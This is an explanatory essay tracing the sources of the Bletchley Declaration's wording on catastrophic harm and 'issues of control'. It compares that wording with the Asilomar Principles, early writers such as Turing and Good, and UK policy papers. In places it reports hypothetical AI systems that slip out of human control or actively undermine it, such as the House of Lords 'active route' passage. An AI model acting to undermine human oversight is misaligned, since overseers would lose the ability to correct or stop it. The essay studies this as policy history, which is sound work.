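# Where the Bletchley Declaration's language on catastrophic harm and loss of control came from

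## What the Bletchley Declaration says about catastrophic harm and control

The Bletchley Declaration is a statement on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union published it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the two-day AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia among the countries. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. The Declaration is about 1,300 words long, according to the trade news site SiliconANGLE (2023).

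The declaration is non-binding. The governments "resolve", "affirm" and "encourage", but they set no penalties, and their only dated commitment is to meet again in 2024. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) lists the EU's endorsement under "Approval of non-binding instruments". It also shows that member states voted on the communiqué, as officials then called the declaration, from 27 to 30 October, so the text was probably almost final before the summit began.

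The origin of two phrases in the Bletchley Declaration is uncertain. The Declaration says there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, and it gives "unintended issues of control" as one source of risk. AI researchers had voiced similar worries for years. We need to compare the exact wording to tell whether the drafters borrowed older language or wrote their own.

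### The fourth paragraph

Both phrases appear in the Declaration's fourth paragraph. The governments begin by placing "particular safety risks" at the "frontier" of AI. By this they mean highly capable general-purpose models that could perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as some narrow AI (systems for a single task or a few related ones) with capabilities that cause harm. Many later models meet the general-purpose standard if "today" means the day of the summit, but only the newest do if it means the day of reading.

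In the next sentence, the governments attribute substantial risks to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Misuse means deliberately using an AI system for a bad purpose, such as having a model write code for a cyberattack. Issues of control arise when a system does something other than what people meant it to do. The adjectives "intentional" and "unintended" distinguish the two by whether people intend the harm. The word "issues" is mild and could cover a model that occasionally ignores an instruction as well as one that nobody can shut down. In its scope paper for the summit, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, the UK government had used a stronger term, "loss of control risks", for its second category of risk.

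The Bletchley Declaration says these issues exist "in part" because the capabilities of these models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The original sentence is awkward and seems to lack a verb such as "arise" after "These issues". Editing may have caused this, though one awkward sentence is weak evidence. The explanation applies to both misuse and control, because developers who do not know what a model can do cannot foresee what a malicious user will get out of it or how it will behave on its own. "In part" leaves room for other causes, which the governments do not name.

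The fourth sentence names cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields of special concern, then adds disinformation, which the governments treat as an existing risk that frontier AI "may amplify". These examples concern misuse more than loss of control. The UK government had used biological and cyber attacks to illustrate misuse in its scope paper, and the declaration gives no comparable example of a failure of control.

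The strongest word, "catastrophic", appears only in the fifth sentence, where the governments see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", stemming from the models' "most significant capabilities". "Even" puts catastrophe at the top of a scale that starts at "serious". "Deliberate or unintentional" repeats the earlier division between misuse and control, so a reader may fairly infer that a failure of control could be catastrophic. The Declaration does not say so directly, and "catastrophic" and "control" never appear in the same sentence. The governments give no probability or date, and they do not say how much harm would count as a catastrophe. They close the paragraph by calling it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of actions to address them.

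Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, welcomed the declaration on the day it came out. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he wrote that the governments had agreed on a potential for catastrophic harms "from future developments if safety is not made a priority". Both qualifications are small additions of his own. The declaration does not make the potential for harm conditional on neglecting safety, and its definition of the frontier includes models that only match the best of the day, so it is not limited to future developments.

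"Catastrophic" appears once in the declaration and "issues of control" appears twice, while "loss of control", "existential" and "extinction" do not appear at all. The second mention of "issues of control" is in the seventh paragraph, on the duties of developers, where the governments ask for openness about plans to monitor potentially harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". Misuse again comes before control, but the adjectives and the reference to alignment are gone. Because the pairing recurs even in this shorter form, it looks like a set formula.

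The declaration does not use the word "existential", even though people at and around the summit used it and argued over it. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes the summit's readout, according to which current systems "do not present an existential risk". He also quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice president, who asked in London on the summit's first day whether a faulty algorithm that removes an old man from his healthcare plan is "not existential for him".

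### Alignment, loss of control and existential risk

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers or users intend. A sales program that meets its target by deceiving customers is misaligned if the company wanted honest sales. Some writers also use the word for the work of making a system aligned. *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper of 25 October 2023, defines alignment in its glossary as a process, with "human values and intentions" as the standard. The governments at Bletchley wrote only of "human intent", a phrase that Fortune (2023) highlighted in its report that day. The 28 countries may have found it easier to agree on intent than on values.

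Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control". If a system misbehaves for an hour until an engineer switches it off, that is not loss of control under this definition, though it might still be an "issue of control".

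A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026 distinguishes two ways people could lose control of AI, one passive and one active. In the passive route, people stop overseeing AI systems properly, either because the systems' decisions are too fast or opaque to follow or because competitors are automating and nobody wants to fall behind. In the active route, the AI system itself undermines human control, either because someone designed it to or because it is misaligned. In its discussion paper, the UK government said the active route requires a system with both a disposition to reduce human control and the capabilities to succeed against countermeasures.

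Control and alignment differ, though the drafters linked them with the loose phrase "relating to". The law paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats them as closely related problems that people often confuse. A misaligned system may be easy to switch off, while a system that does just what its owner wants may be impossible for anyone else to stop. Even specialists have not settled what the terms mean. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reviews a range of writing on the subject and finds that that writing leaves "control" undefined.

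This looseness shows in how later readers handle the Bletchley phrase. The House of Lords Library describes the passage as being about "AI risks including loss of control", then quotes the sentence, which says "issues of control". Bengio and colleagues are more careful, keeping "issues of control" when they summarise the declaration and using "loss of control" only in their own analysis.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Catastrophe is a broader category, and most catastrophes are not existential: a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people would be catastrophic, but humanity could recover from it. Loss of control could also vary in severity. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the marginalisation or extinction of humanity among its hypothesised outcomes, but notes that the consequences "would not necessarily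 be catastrophic". It draws a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Catastrophe could also happen without loss of control, for instance through misuse. A government that endorsed the word "catastrophic" therefore neither acknowledged a risk of extinction nor ruled one out.

### How to judge whether one text descends from another

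Evidence that one text descends from another comes in three grades:

- Shared wording, the strongest, is a run of the same words in both texts, above all an unusual run.
- Shared structure is the same set of parts in the same order, with different words. The scope paper and the declaration have this in common: misuse first, control second.
- Shared idea, the weakest, is the same claim in other words and another arrangement. Two writers can easily reach it independently.

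The rarer a shared word or phrase is, the stronger the evidence that one writer borrowed it from another. Suppose a dam inspector wrote in 2015, "Neglect can bring catastrophic flooding, and it starts with a slow forgetting of the gates," and a ministry wrote in 2020, "The catastrophic failure of a dam often follows a slow forgetting of the gates." Both sentences contain "catastrophic", but that proves next to nothing, because it is the ordinary word for a dam failure. Two writers are much less likely to come up with "a slow forgetting of the gates" independently, so the ministry had very likely read the inspector or someone who quoted him.

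The more distinctive a phrase in the Bletchley Declaration is, the more it helps identify a source. "Catastrophic" helps little, because insurers, engineers and climate scientists use the word all the time. "Serious, even catastrophic" helps a little more, because a writer had to choose to go from "serious" to "catastrophic". "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" helps the most, and an earlier text containing those words would be a strong candidate for a source.

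The history of the neighbouring phrase "frontier AI", which Nerlich (2023) traced in *Frontier AI*, a post on a University of Nottingham blog, offers a real example. She found the phrase in a March 2018 *China Daily* report on a speech by China's science minister, where it meant advanced research and carried no hint of danger. In September 2023, the UK's taskforce on AI safety explained its new name, Frontier AI Taskforce, by referring to models with "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Nerlich matched that definition to a blog post that Markus Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager had written for the Centre for the Governance of AI that July. The thirteen words they share make it close to certain that the taskforce's definition was borrowed from the July post, directly or through a go-between, though the two-word label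 alone is no evidence of a link between the Chinese and British uses.

Even a long match is evidence of borrowing only if the supposed source is earlier, which can be hard to establish. The declaration's definition of the frontier shares eleven consecutive words, from "match" to "models", with the glossary of the discussion paper, which came out a week before the summit. But a draft of the declaration already existed on 16 October, and the same government was behind both documents, so publication dates alone cannot show which document borrowed from the other.

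The other check is whether both texts could draw on a third. In the discussion paper, the UK government wrote that loss of control would be a catastrophic risk only if AI systems were "given or gain some control over systems with significant impacts". The House of Lords Library has nearly the same clause, but its footnotes cite the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and *Future risks of frontier AI*, a Government Office for Science paper that is also an annex to the discussion paper. The two passages may well share a source, rather than one being the source of the other. One word differs, and it changes the scale of the danger. The risk is "catastrophic" in the discussion paper and "existential" in the Library's text.

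### Two rival answers

On one view, the governments took their language from existing arguments about AI risk. By 2017, when AI researchers and others drew up the Asilomar AI Principles at a conference in California, advocates were already arguing that advanced AI could do enormous harm and that people might fail to control it. They kept making this case for the next six years, so officials who needed a text in 2023 would have found the concepts available, along with people eager to explain them. The continuity of the ideas supports this view.

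The other view is that officials and negotiators wrote the passage afresh in 2023. According to Nerlich, the use of "frontier" for models dangerous enough to need special rules was new that year, and the text had to be acceptable to China as well as to the United States and the European Union. Fortune's description of the declaration as a snapshot of what the countries "currently understand" fits this view better. This view leaves open who supplied the words. Nerlich quotes Jack Stilgoe, a summit participant, who complained that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda", and CSIS reports similar accusations from civil society groups.

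If the Declaration's wording was inherited, the 2017 texts should contain some of its rarer features: the step from "serious" to "catastrophic", the pairing of misuse with control, or the link between control and human intent. If the wording dates from 2023, the closest matches should be in documents from the months before the summit. The idea could also be old and the wording new, in which case one view would be right about the idea and the other about the wording. Even an old idea need not have come from Asilomar. The House of Lords Library traces concern about loss of control to the early days of computer science and cites Alan Turing, who had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, so the 2017 texts and the Declaration could both have drawn on that earlier concern.

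## The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 and the ideas behind them

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements on how people should develop AI and prepare for its effects. They came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, on the California coast. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, hosted the conference. The principles address catastrophic risk, human control and alignment, and predate the Bletchley Declaration by almost seven years. If the governments inherited the declaration's language, the principles are a likely source.

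### How the attendees wrote and chose the principles

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the institute's staff read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage it, and shortened the list by looking for overlaps. They then surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily based on the answers. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft and produced several new principles and competing versions of some old ones. The organisers then surveyed everyone on each version, and every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

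Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference and signed the principles, compared them to a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies. He told Conn in *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017) that FLI had consolidated sets of principles from groups such as Stanford, the engineering body IEEE and the White House. This makes the principles' influence harder to trace, because a later writer who uses the same word may have taken it from one of those older sets.

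Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists about 160 attendees. Among them were the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI. All came by invitation, and Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that the public could read the principles afterwards but had no part in setting the agenda. They wrongly give the number of participants as over 1,000 and wrongly count the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker among the absent critics, although the caption to FLI's group photograph names her. Their objection still holds, because the 90% support was support within a selected group.

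Requiring near-unanimity also favours statements that few people could reject. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Conn "How could I disagree?" about the principle on catastrophic risk in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017).

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had published the principles by 2 February 2017, the date of its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which mentions thousands of signatures. Its current web page, *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), is dated 11 August and gives a total of 5,720 signatures.

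### What the relevant principles say

Six of the 23 bear on the two Bletchley phrases:

- Principle 10, Value Alignment: designers should build highly autonomous AI systems in such a way that their goals and behaviour can be relied on to "align with human values throughout their operation".
- Principle 16, Human Control: people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in order to accomplish "human-chosen objectives".
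- Principle 19, Capability Caution: as there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".
- Principle 20, Importance: people should plan for advanced AI and manage it with "commensurate care and resources", as it may bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth".
- Principle 21, Risks: people must plan for and mitigate the risks of AI systems, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact".
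- Principle 22, Recursive Self-Improvement: if a system's design lets it improve or copy itself so that its quality or quantity could grow rapidly, people must apply "strict safety and control measures".

Principles 10 and 16 come under the heading "Ethics and Values", and 19 to 22 under "Longer-term Issues". The document does not contain the phrase "loss of control", but it uses "control" four times, each with a different meaning: people's control of their own data (12), their choice to delegate decisions (16), the power of whoever controls advanced AI (17) and precautions for self-improving systems (22).

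The signers disagreed about principle 21. Its phrase "expected impact" suggests multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought this calculation gave good reason for concern, since even a small probability of extinction produces a very large expected harm when multiplied by everyone it would affect. Lin objected that if a catastrophe is big enough, the product stays huge even at a probability of 0.000001%, which may mislead planners. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group working on AI risk, found the principle too vague. He thought attention should go where it would be most useful, which is not always the largest risk. He proposed his own version, which stated that machines with human-level abilities across many domains pose "enormous global accident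 risks" if people mishandle them.

### Older sources for control and catastrophe

People worried about machines taking control before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, Turing reasoned that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He credited the idea to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

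Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closer to the Bletchley phrase. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a machine that acts too fast for people to interrupt it. He wrote that they had better be sure the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really desire. Wiener was already linking control to intent, because a machine's purpose most needs to match its makers' wishes when nobody can step in.

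I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, supplied the idea behind principle 22. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything else, he wrote, provided the first such machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

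Much of the later vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher. In a 2002 paper on human extinction, he distinguished existential risks from disasters from which humanity could recover. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he used "control problem" for the task of ensuring that a machine far more intelligent than people does not act against their interests. He divided possible solutions into two groups, limiting what the machine can do and shaping its goals. Researchers now usually discuss the second group as alignment. According to his research group, the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom spoke at Asilomar about how the control problem interacts with governance. The principles do not use the term "control problem".

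A more direct source is the open letter on research priorities that followed FLI's first conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015. More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The signatories included Russell, Bostrom and all three founders of DeepMind. They wanted research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and the phrase "do what we want" recurs in the second Asilomar principle, on research funding. Some of the same people were behind both texts, so the letter is a plausible source for this small piece of wording.

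The research agenda published with the letter has a section on control, meaning people's ability to correct a system once it is running. It also quotes a concern raised in a Stanford study, that "we could one day lose control of AI systems" if superintelligent machines do not act in accordance with human wishes. That sentence mentions both loss of control and a mismatch with human wishes, just as the Declaration mentions "issues of control" and "human intent" in one sentence. None of the 23 principles combines the two so closely. The agenda and the Declaration share this idea but word it differently, and the Stanford concern is about superintelligence, while the governments wrote about the models of 2023.

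### The split between accident and misuse

The governments at Bletchley listed both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control" as sources of risk. People at Asilomar were familiar with the distinction. Bengio told FLI that he feared people might deal with AI "in an irresponsible way or maliciously". Weld said he worried much more about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill all Americans than about a system deciding to do so by itself.

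Principle 9, the only one that uses the word "misuse", has a trace of this. It states that designers and builders of advanced AI are stakeholders in the moral implications of the systems' "use, misuse, and actions". The last two nouns separate what people do with a system from what the system does. Principle 9 is about the responsibility of developers, as is the Declaration's seventh paragraph. In the UK government's published text, that paragraph states that those who develop frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and it mentions misuse and issues of control in the next sentence. This is the closest structural match between the principles and the Declaration, but it is weak evidence of influence, since lawyers and engineers have long discussed what makers owe the public when a product fails or someone abuses it.

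Researchers at first wrote about the two halves separately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. In one example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designers rewarded it for cleaning but overlooked the need to protect the vase.

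*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues, many of them at Oxford and Cambridge, covers only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. It therefore excludes accidents. It divides the threats into digital, physical and political security, with examples such as automated phishing, drone attacks and targeted propaganda. It is also limited to technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Its time frame was closer to that of the governments at Bletchley, who described models of the day, than the Asilomar signatories' "longer-term issues" had been.

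The following year, in *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure* (2019), an essay for the law and security site Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe described the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse as the prevailing one and argued that it leaves too much out. In their account, misuse is people using AI unethically, and an accident is a system behaving in ways nobody intended. Both terms focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on the person who misused the system or the engineer who built it badly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted people to ask what had made that step likely. For instance, a company that fears a rival may release a system before it is safe, though nobody there wants an accident. They called such dangers structural risks. The governments at Bletchley left these out of their sentence on substantial risks, which kept to misuse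 and accidents.

The pair was common by 2019, so its presence in the Declaration does not point to any particular source. The second half is more informative, because someone following Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have written "accidents" where the governments wrote "issues of control". The two terms differ in meaning. A self-driving car that misreads a road sign and crashes has had an accident, but few people would call that a loss of control over AI. The substitution must have come from another source or from the drafters themselves.

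### The six principles beside the two phrases

Principle 10 comes closest to the Declaration's wording. Its "align with human values" resembles the Declaration's "alignment with human intent", but researchers and companies used such expressions every day by 2023, and "values" and "intent" mean different things. Values are broader, because a system may do exactly what its owner intends and violate everyone else's values. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI researcher who had attended the conference, wrote in a post called *Clarifying "AI alignment"* that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Lin had already pointed out the drawback of such a standard, which is that people want all sorts of things, some of them bad. The Declaration's use of "intent" is closer to Christiano's definition than to principle 10. Principle 10 shares an idea and a little wording with the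 Declaration's phrase on control, but it does not match the phrase on catastrophic harm.

Principle 16, "Human Control", is less closely linked to the declaration than its title suggests. The principle does not deal with catastrophe, and it concerns delegation, which people choose, whereas the declaration refers to "unintended" issues of control. A society that delegated too many decisions could still end up unable to take them back, so the two texts touch on the same danger. The principle's phrase "human-chosen objectives" also loosely shares an idea with the declaration's "human intent".

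Principle 19 and the Bletchley Declaration both admit ignorance about AI capabilities. The Asilomar signatories refused to guess how far capabilities would go, and the governments explained the risks partly by saying that the capabilities of frontier models are "hard to predict". The signatories did not know what future systems might do, though, while the governments did not fully know what existing ones could already do. The similarity is in the declaration's explanation for its phrases on catastrophic harm and loss of control, rather than in the phrases themselves.

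Principle 20 doesn't match the Declaration's language on either catastrophic harm or loss of control. It is closest to the Declaration's opening, where the governments wrote that AI has the potential "to transform and enhance human wellbeing". The governments were hopeful there, but the Asilomar signatories left open whether the "profound change" in Principle 20 would be good.

Principle 21 uses the word "catastrophic" much as the Declaration does. "Especially" picks out the worst of a range of risks, as "even" does in "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But the Asilomar range does not begin with "serious", and it extends to "existential", a word that the governments left out. One common adjective is too little to count as shared wording, so this too is a shared idea. Principle 21 does not mention what might cause a catastrophe, so it has no counterpart to the Declaration's phrase about control.

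Principle 22, under the same heading, does contain the word "control", but it means a precaution that people take, whereas the Bletchley Declaration treats control as something that may be lost. The principle also ties control to machines that improve or copy themselves, which the Declaration does not mention. A call for strict control measures presumably reflects a fear of losing control, so the two texts share that idea, though it is only implicit in the principle.

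### The case for descent

The argument that the Asilomar principles influenced the declaration rests on the combination of topics they cover and on the people behind them. The attendees covered alignment, human control, uncertain capabilities and catastrophic risk in fewer than 25 sentences or so, and they could point to thousands of signatures. An official looking for a text AI researchers had already agreed on would have found few shorter ones.

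Many of the same people were prominent in 2023. Bengio, Hassabis, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had all signed the principles, and that year they signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction. Altman, who had been at the conference, signed the statement as well. British institutes also took part in the conference. CSER (2017) reported that all three of its founders had spoken or sat on panels at Asilomar and that two sister institutes, in Cambridge and Oxford, had sent people. Some of the signatories later advised the British government. Blue and Hogan, who are hostile to the principles, still credit them with setting the agenda for later frameworks.

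The ideas probably reached London through people who had endorsed them in 2017, but this evidence does not show that anyone consulted the principles while drafting the declaration. Bengio or Hassabis could have explained the risk of losing control without quoting a document, and both had plenty of newer material to draw on.

### The case against

Under Principle 21, people must prepare for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, so someone who thought the impact close to zero could sign in good conscience. Weld signed despite his unease about what he took to be an implicit premise, that AI was quite likely to pose an existential risk. The governments at Bletchley agreed that there "is potential" for catastrophic harm and that it stems from the most significant capabilities of "these AI models", which is much harder to agree on than a duty to prepare.

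The rest of the passage is also missing from the 2017 text. The principles don't single out a class of "frontier" models by comparison with the best of the day. They don't pair misuse with control, apart from the three nouns in principle 9, and those on catastrophe concern the longer term. A drafter who started from the principles would have had to drop "existential", replace "values" with "intent", add misuse and describe the danger as present rather than future.

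Other documents from 2023 used the principles openly. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published that March, quoted principle 20 in full. In June, a member of California's legislature introduced a resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), to support all 23 as guiding values. The Declaration does not cite the principles, but this is only weak evidence against a link, because diplomats seldom credit a non-profit organisation in a joint statement. The absence of any distinctive phrase from the principles is stronger evidence, because people who borrow without acknowledgement usually keep some of the wording.

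## Extreme AI risk in British policy papers, 2018 to March 2023

If the language of Asilomar reached Bletchley through the British state, there should be traces of it in the AI papers British institutions published in between. The main ones are a House of Lords committee report (April 2018), a roadmap by the government's advisory AI Council (January 2021), the National AI Strategy (September 2021), and a white paper, which is a formal statement of planned policy (March 2023). The strategy and the white paper matter most, because the government issued both and later hosted the summit.

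### The Lords committee of 2018

The House of Lords appointed a select committee on AI on 29 June 2017, less than six months after the Asilomar conference. The committee heard 57 witnesses and received 223 written submissions. It visited DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis had signed the Asilomar principles, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which studies the long-term risks of AI. In SCL's *AI*, an article for the Society for Computers and Law, a committee member cited as context for the report Elon Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and Stephen Hawking's warning that it could end the human race.

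In *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence set aside warnings about superintelligent machines. The members wrote in the summary that they had discussed such machines but believed the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They based this view on the state of the technology, citing evidence from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge and reporting "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI as a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and possibly greater ones. Unless they stated otherwise, they used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems, so the machines that most worried the Asilomar signatories were largely outside the report's scope. The members also had some reason to discount new predictions because they had reviewed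 the history of the field, in which some researchers in the 1960s claimed they would solve machine intelligence "within a generation".

The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a blog post published the day after the committee's report, disputed this. It focused mainly on what the committee had left out, and cited Hawking in reply. Within the committee there was apparently little disagreement. When the chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, opened a debate on the report that November, he praised the committee's "high degree of unanimity", according to Hansard (2018), the official record of Parliament.

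The committee did address misuse and accidents on an ordinary scale. It asked the Law Commission to clarify the law on AI systems that malfunction and cause harm. It urged researchers to consider how others might use their work maliciously, and wanted funding bodies to require applicants to show awareness of this risk. It cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published only two months earlier, on the danger of automated phishing. Work from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes could therefore reach Westminster quickly, but the work cited here concerned near-term misuse.

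The committee's members did not list the Asilomar principles in their chapter on ethics, where one would most expect to find them. They listed principles from IBM and the software company Sage, DeepMind's ethics unit, the Partnership on AI, IEEE, the British Standards Institution and others. IBM had announced its principles in January 2017, the same month as the Asilomar conference.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence then proposed five principles of its own. The first was that AI should serve "the common good and benefit of humanity". The last Asilomar principle, headed "Common Good", is also about benefiting all humanity, but such phrases are too common to show that the committee borrowed them. The fifth was that nobody should give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This is the closest the committee came to the question of control,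 though the principle, like Asilomar's principle 16, concerns power that people choose to hand over.

The committee also recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to create a common framework for the ethical development and deployment of AI. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) presented the whole report in those terms, and the committee proposed no action on AGI. The British government held an AI summit nearly four years after the recommended deadline, but for a different purpose.

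### The AI Council's roadmap

The UK AI Council addressed its roadmap to a government that did not yet have a national AI strategy. The roadmap's *Executive summary*, published on 6 January 2021, begins with an estimate that AI could raise British GDP by 10% in 2030 and suggests near-term directions for every government department. The full *AI Roadmap* has sections on start-ups, health and social care, climate change, and defence and security.

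techUK's *AI Council publish AI Roadmap report*, a notice from the technology industry's trade association, lists recommendations for more public investment and for "moonshots", ambitious research projects that it describes as "high-risk". The risk there is presumably that the research will fail. The legal blog Inside Privacy picked out a proposed Public Interest Data Bill to protect people against "automation and collective harms", and the need to counteract public suspicion of AI. "Collective harms" could cover a catastrophe in principle, but the Council used the phrase in a proposal about data law, a long way from the danger of a system that nobody can control.

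In February 2021, the UK government replied to a follow-up report with its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. It told Clement-Jones that the Council's roadmap echoed his committee's message, which it understood as a call for greater ambition. Nothing in this exchange foreshadows what the government wrote about AGI seven months later.

### The 2021 sentence on non-aligned AGI

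The UK Government published its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", on 22 September 2021. In it, the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the "unforeseeable changes" that such a system would mean for the UK and the world. Three and a half years earlier, the Lords committee had called many fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". The government now conceded that AGI might seem like science fiction, but said that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

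The government's "first focus" was on the economic and social effects of existing AI systems. It also took a "firm stance" that it should watch how the technology developed, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer the technology in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction".

The passage came with several planned actions. The Office for AI, a government unit, was to coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety and risks, including a review of the government's own technical expertise. Officials were to monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly. A separate resilience strategy would review the approach to emerging technologies, and central government would work with the national security agencies to treat both narrow and more general AI as "a top-level security issue". For risks from "potentially concerning actors", ministers pointed to their powers to block takeovers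 under the National Security and Investment Act. These were mostly promises to assess, watch and review, and the passage placed no new duty on the companies building AI. Under a related promise to set out how it would develop and use AI, the Ministry of Defence published ethical principles and a policy in June 2022.

The 2021 passage shares one important idea with the Declaration, that a system out of line with human wishes could be dangerous, but the wording differs. The government wrote of "non-aligned" AGI in 2021 and of "alignment with human intent" in 2023, and the earlier passage contains neither "catastrophic" nor "control". "Unforeseeable changes" does not imply that the changes would be bad. Neither does "profound change" in Asilomar's principle 20, but the word the two phrases share is a common one.

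The strategy's vocabulary is also a little odd. It uses "non-aligned" where specialists usually write "misaligned" or "unaligned", since "non-aligned" brings to mind the countries that stayed out of the Cold War blocs. It also mentions "nonhuman-aligned systems", which could mean systems aligned with something other than humans. This wording is slight evidence that an official got the idea from researchers and put it into his or her own words.

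It remains unclear who argued for the sentence. The AI Council is one candidate, because the government later credited it with advising on the strategy, but its roadmap gives little reason to think that AGI was among its priorities. Researchers at institutes such as CSER are another candidate. They had worked on such risks for years and had links to Asilomar, but this does not show that they were the source.

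### The white paper of March 2023

Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, presented the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament on 29 March 2023. The government proposed five principles, on matters such as safety, fairness and accountability, for existing regulators to apply without a new law at first. Extreme risk comes up in a box about coordinating risk assessment, where the government planned a central unit to monitor, among other things, "'high impact but low probability' risks", such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" and AI biosecurity risks.

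The wording is unlikely to be a later insertion, although the online text was updated on 3 August 2023, after the politics of AI had changed. The correction slip, dated 4 July, lists changes only to the consultation questions, and researchers in Cambridge quoted the same words in their response to the white paper.

"Existential" is a stronger term than anything in the Declaration, but the government gave the risk little weight. It judged the risk improbable and immediately added that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". The unit would keep a ranked register of AI risks. If a priority risk fell outside every regulator's remit, the unit would suggest a remedy, such as widening one regulator's remit. The government's examples elsewhere were of much smaller harms, such as a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity or a lender's AI tool that offers people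 different terms because of their race or gender.

The government put "high impact but low probability" in quotation marks, which suggests it was using a stock phrase from risk management. Asilomar's principle 21 also calls for weighing impact against likelihood, but this is common practice among risk managers in every field.

Even this brief mention pleased people who worked on extreme risk. CSER quoted a researcher who found it "encouraging" and looked forward to advising the government on the new unit. His remark shows that such researchers hoped for influence in 2023, but not that they had already supplied the wording.

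The white paper's closest matches with the Bletchley passage are in sections that have nothing to do with AGI.

| UK Government, March 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|
| "deliberate action of bad actors" | "intentional misuse" |
| "unintended consequence" or "lack of appropriate controls" | "unintended issues of control" |
| decisions made without a human's "express intent or ongoing control" | "alignment with human intent" |
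| outputs "difficult to explain, predict, or control" | capabilities "hard to predict" |

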